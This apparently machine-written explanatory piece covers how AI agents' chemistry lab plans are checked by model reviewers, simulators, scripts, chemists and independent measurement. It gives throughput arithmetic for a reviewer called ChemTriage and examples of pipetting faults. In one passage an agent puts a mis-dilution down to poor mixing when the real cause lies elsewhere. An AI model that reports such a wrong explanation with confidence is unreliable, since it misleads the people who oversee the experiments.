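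Checking AI output also takes up some of the time AI saves, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). These are the scientists' own estimates, from many fields, and most of the study's authors work for companies that sell AI. But the study also found a bottleneck, which is not a result that favors those companies' products. AI is not helping researchers as much in the laboratory, where chemists do much of their testing, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives an economic reason, which is that the cost of generating a hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of testing one physically will probably stay high without major investment.

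Model reviewers relieve this pressure only if they approve most of the sound plans. Suppose agents write 100 plans a week, five of which have a missing fact or a contradiction, and a chemist has time to review 20. At its measured rates, ChemTriage would approve about 37 plans a week, including a flawed one about once every two weeks. About 1% of approved plans would be flawed, compared with 5% of all plans. But ChemTriage would hold back the other 63, of which about 59 are sound.

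The chemist would then have three times as many plans to review as time allows, and would have to rush, let plans wait or approve some unread. ChemTriage costs only about 16 cents per plan, but most of the expense is the chemist's time spent on needless holds, which the study's cost figures leave out.

### What each check can catch

The checks examine different things, so an error that passes one may be obvious to another.

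| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Impossible movements, empty or overfull vessels | Missing stirring, effects that its model leaves out |
| Scripted recalculation | Wrong arithmetic or units | Wrong inputs or assumptions |
| Second model | Conflicts between a plan and the records | Mistakes that both models make |
| Chemist reading the plan | Unsuitable chemistry, misunderstood goals | Small omissions, faults that arise during the run |
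| Independent measurement | A wrong result, whatever caused it | Hazards during the run, properties it does not measure |

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Google that keeps a digital copy of a robotic workbench and tries out every set of commands on it first. In one case, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead. A chemist reading the plan would almost certainly have missed the 0.8-millimetre difference.

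The same simulator passed a dilution procedure that gave badly wrong concentrations. Each step should have halved the dye concentration, but for most dyes it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. If every step diluted a dye by a factor of 1.45, it would be about 25 times too concentrated after ten steps. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements and attributed it to poor mixing. A person then watched a video of the wells and found that the robot was pipetting at the bottom, where dense dye had settled, and that some tips were pressing against the floor. Raising the tips and mixing across the full depth increased the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

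Another fault shows why repeating a measurement is not an independent check. Seven of the eight pipette channels gave similar readings, and the eighth read at least 28% lower, so it looked faulty. The agent ran controls with dry tips and then changed which tip stayed dry during mixing, and the low reading moved to the dry tip. The other seven had been carrying over dye on their inner walls and delivering about 41% too much. Accepting the majority reading would have given the wrong value every time. These examples come from the system's developers and used only coloured water, but both faults could occur with real reagents.

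A script can return a wrong result when its input is wrong or incomplete. In AutoLabs, an agent had to find the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution but gave the program only the name "ammonia", without the percentage. The program returned the wrong concentration, and using the calculation tools made the results of that experiment worse. A recalculation can also miss an error by repeating the original assumption, just as integrating the dye peaks with different software could not reveal a badly prepared well.

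A chemist can question the assumption itself, which is why the solvent correction in the Chan–Lam project was so valuable. *DISCERN* suggests questions for such a review, such as which evidence would change the agent's claim, but did not test whether asking them helps. Measuring the product comes too late to prevent an accident, but it is the best protection against a false result. Chemists settled more about TEMPO by repeating the work at the bench than they could have by reviewing the agent's reasoning.

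Some omissions get past several checks. In AutoLabs, a model's self-check, an expert and the robot's software all failed to catch the missing stirring commands. A short script that requires a stirring speed for every heated plate would have caught them, but whoever writes it has to know that the agent tends to leave these commands out.
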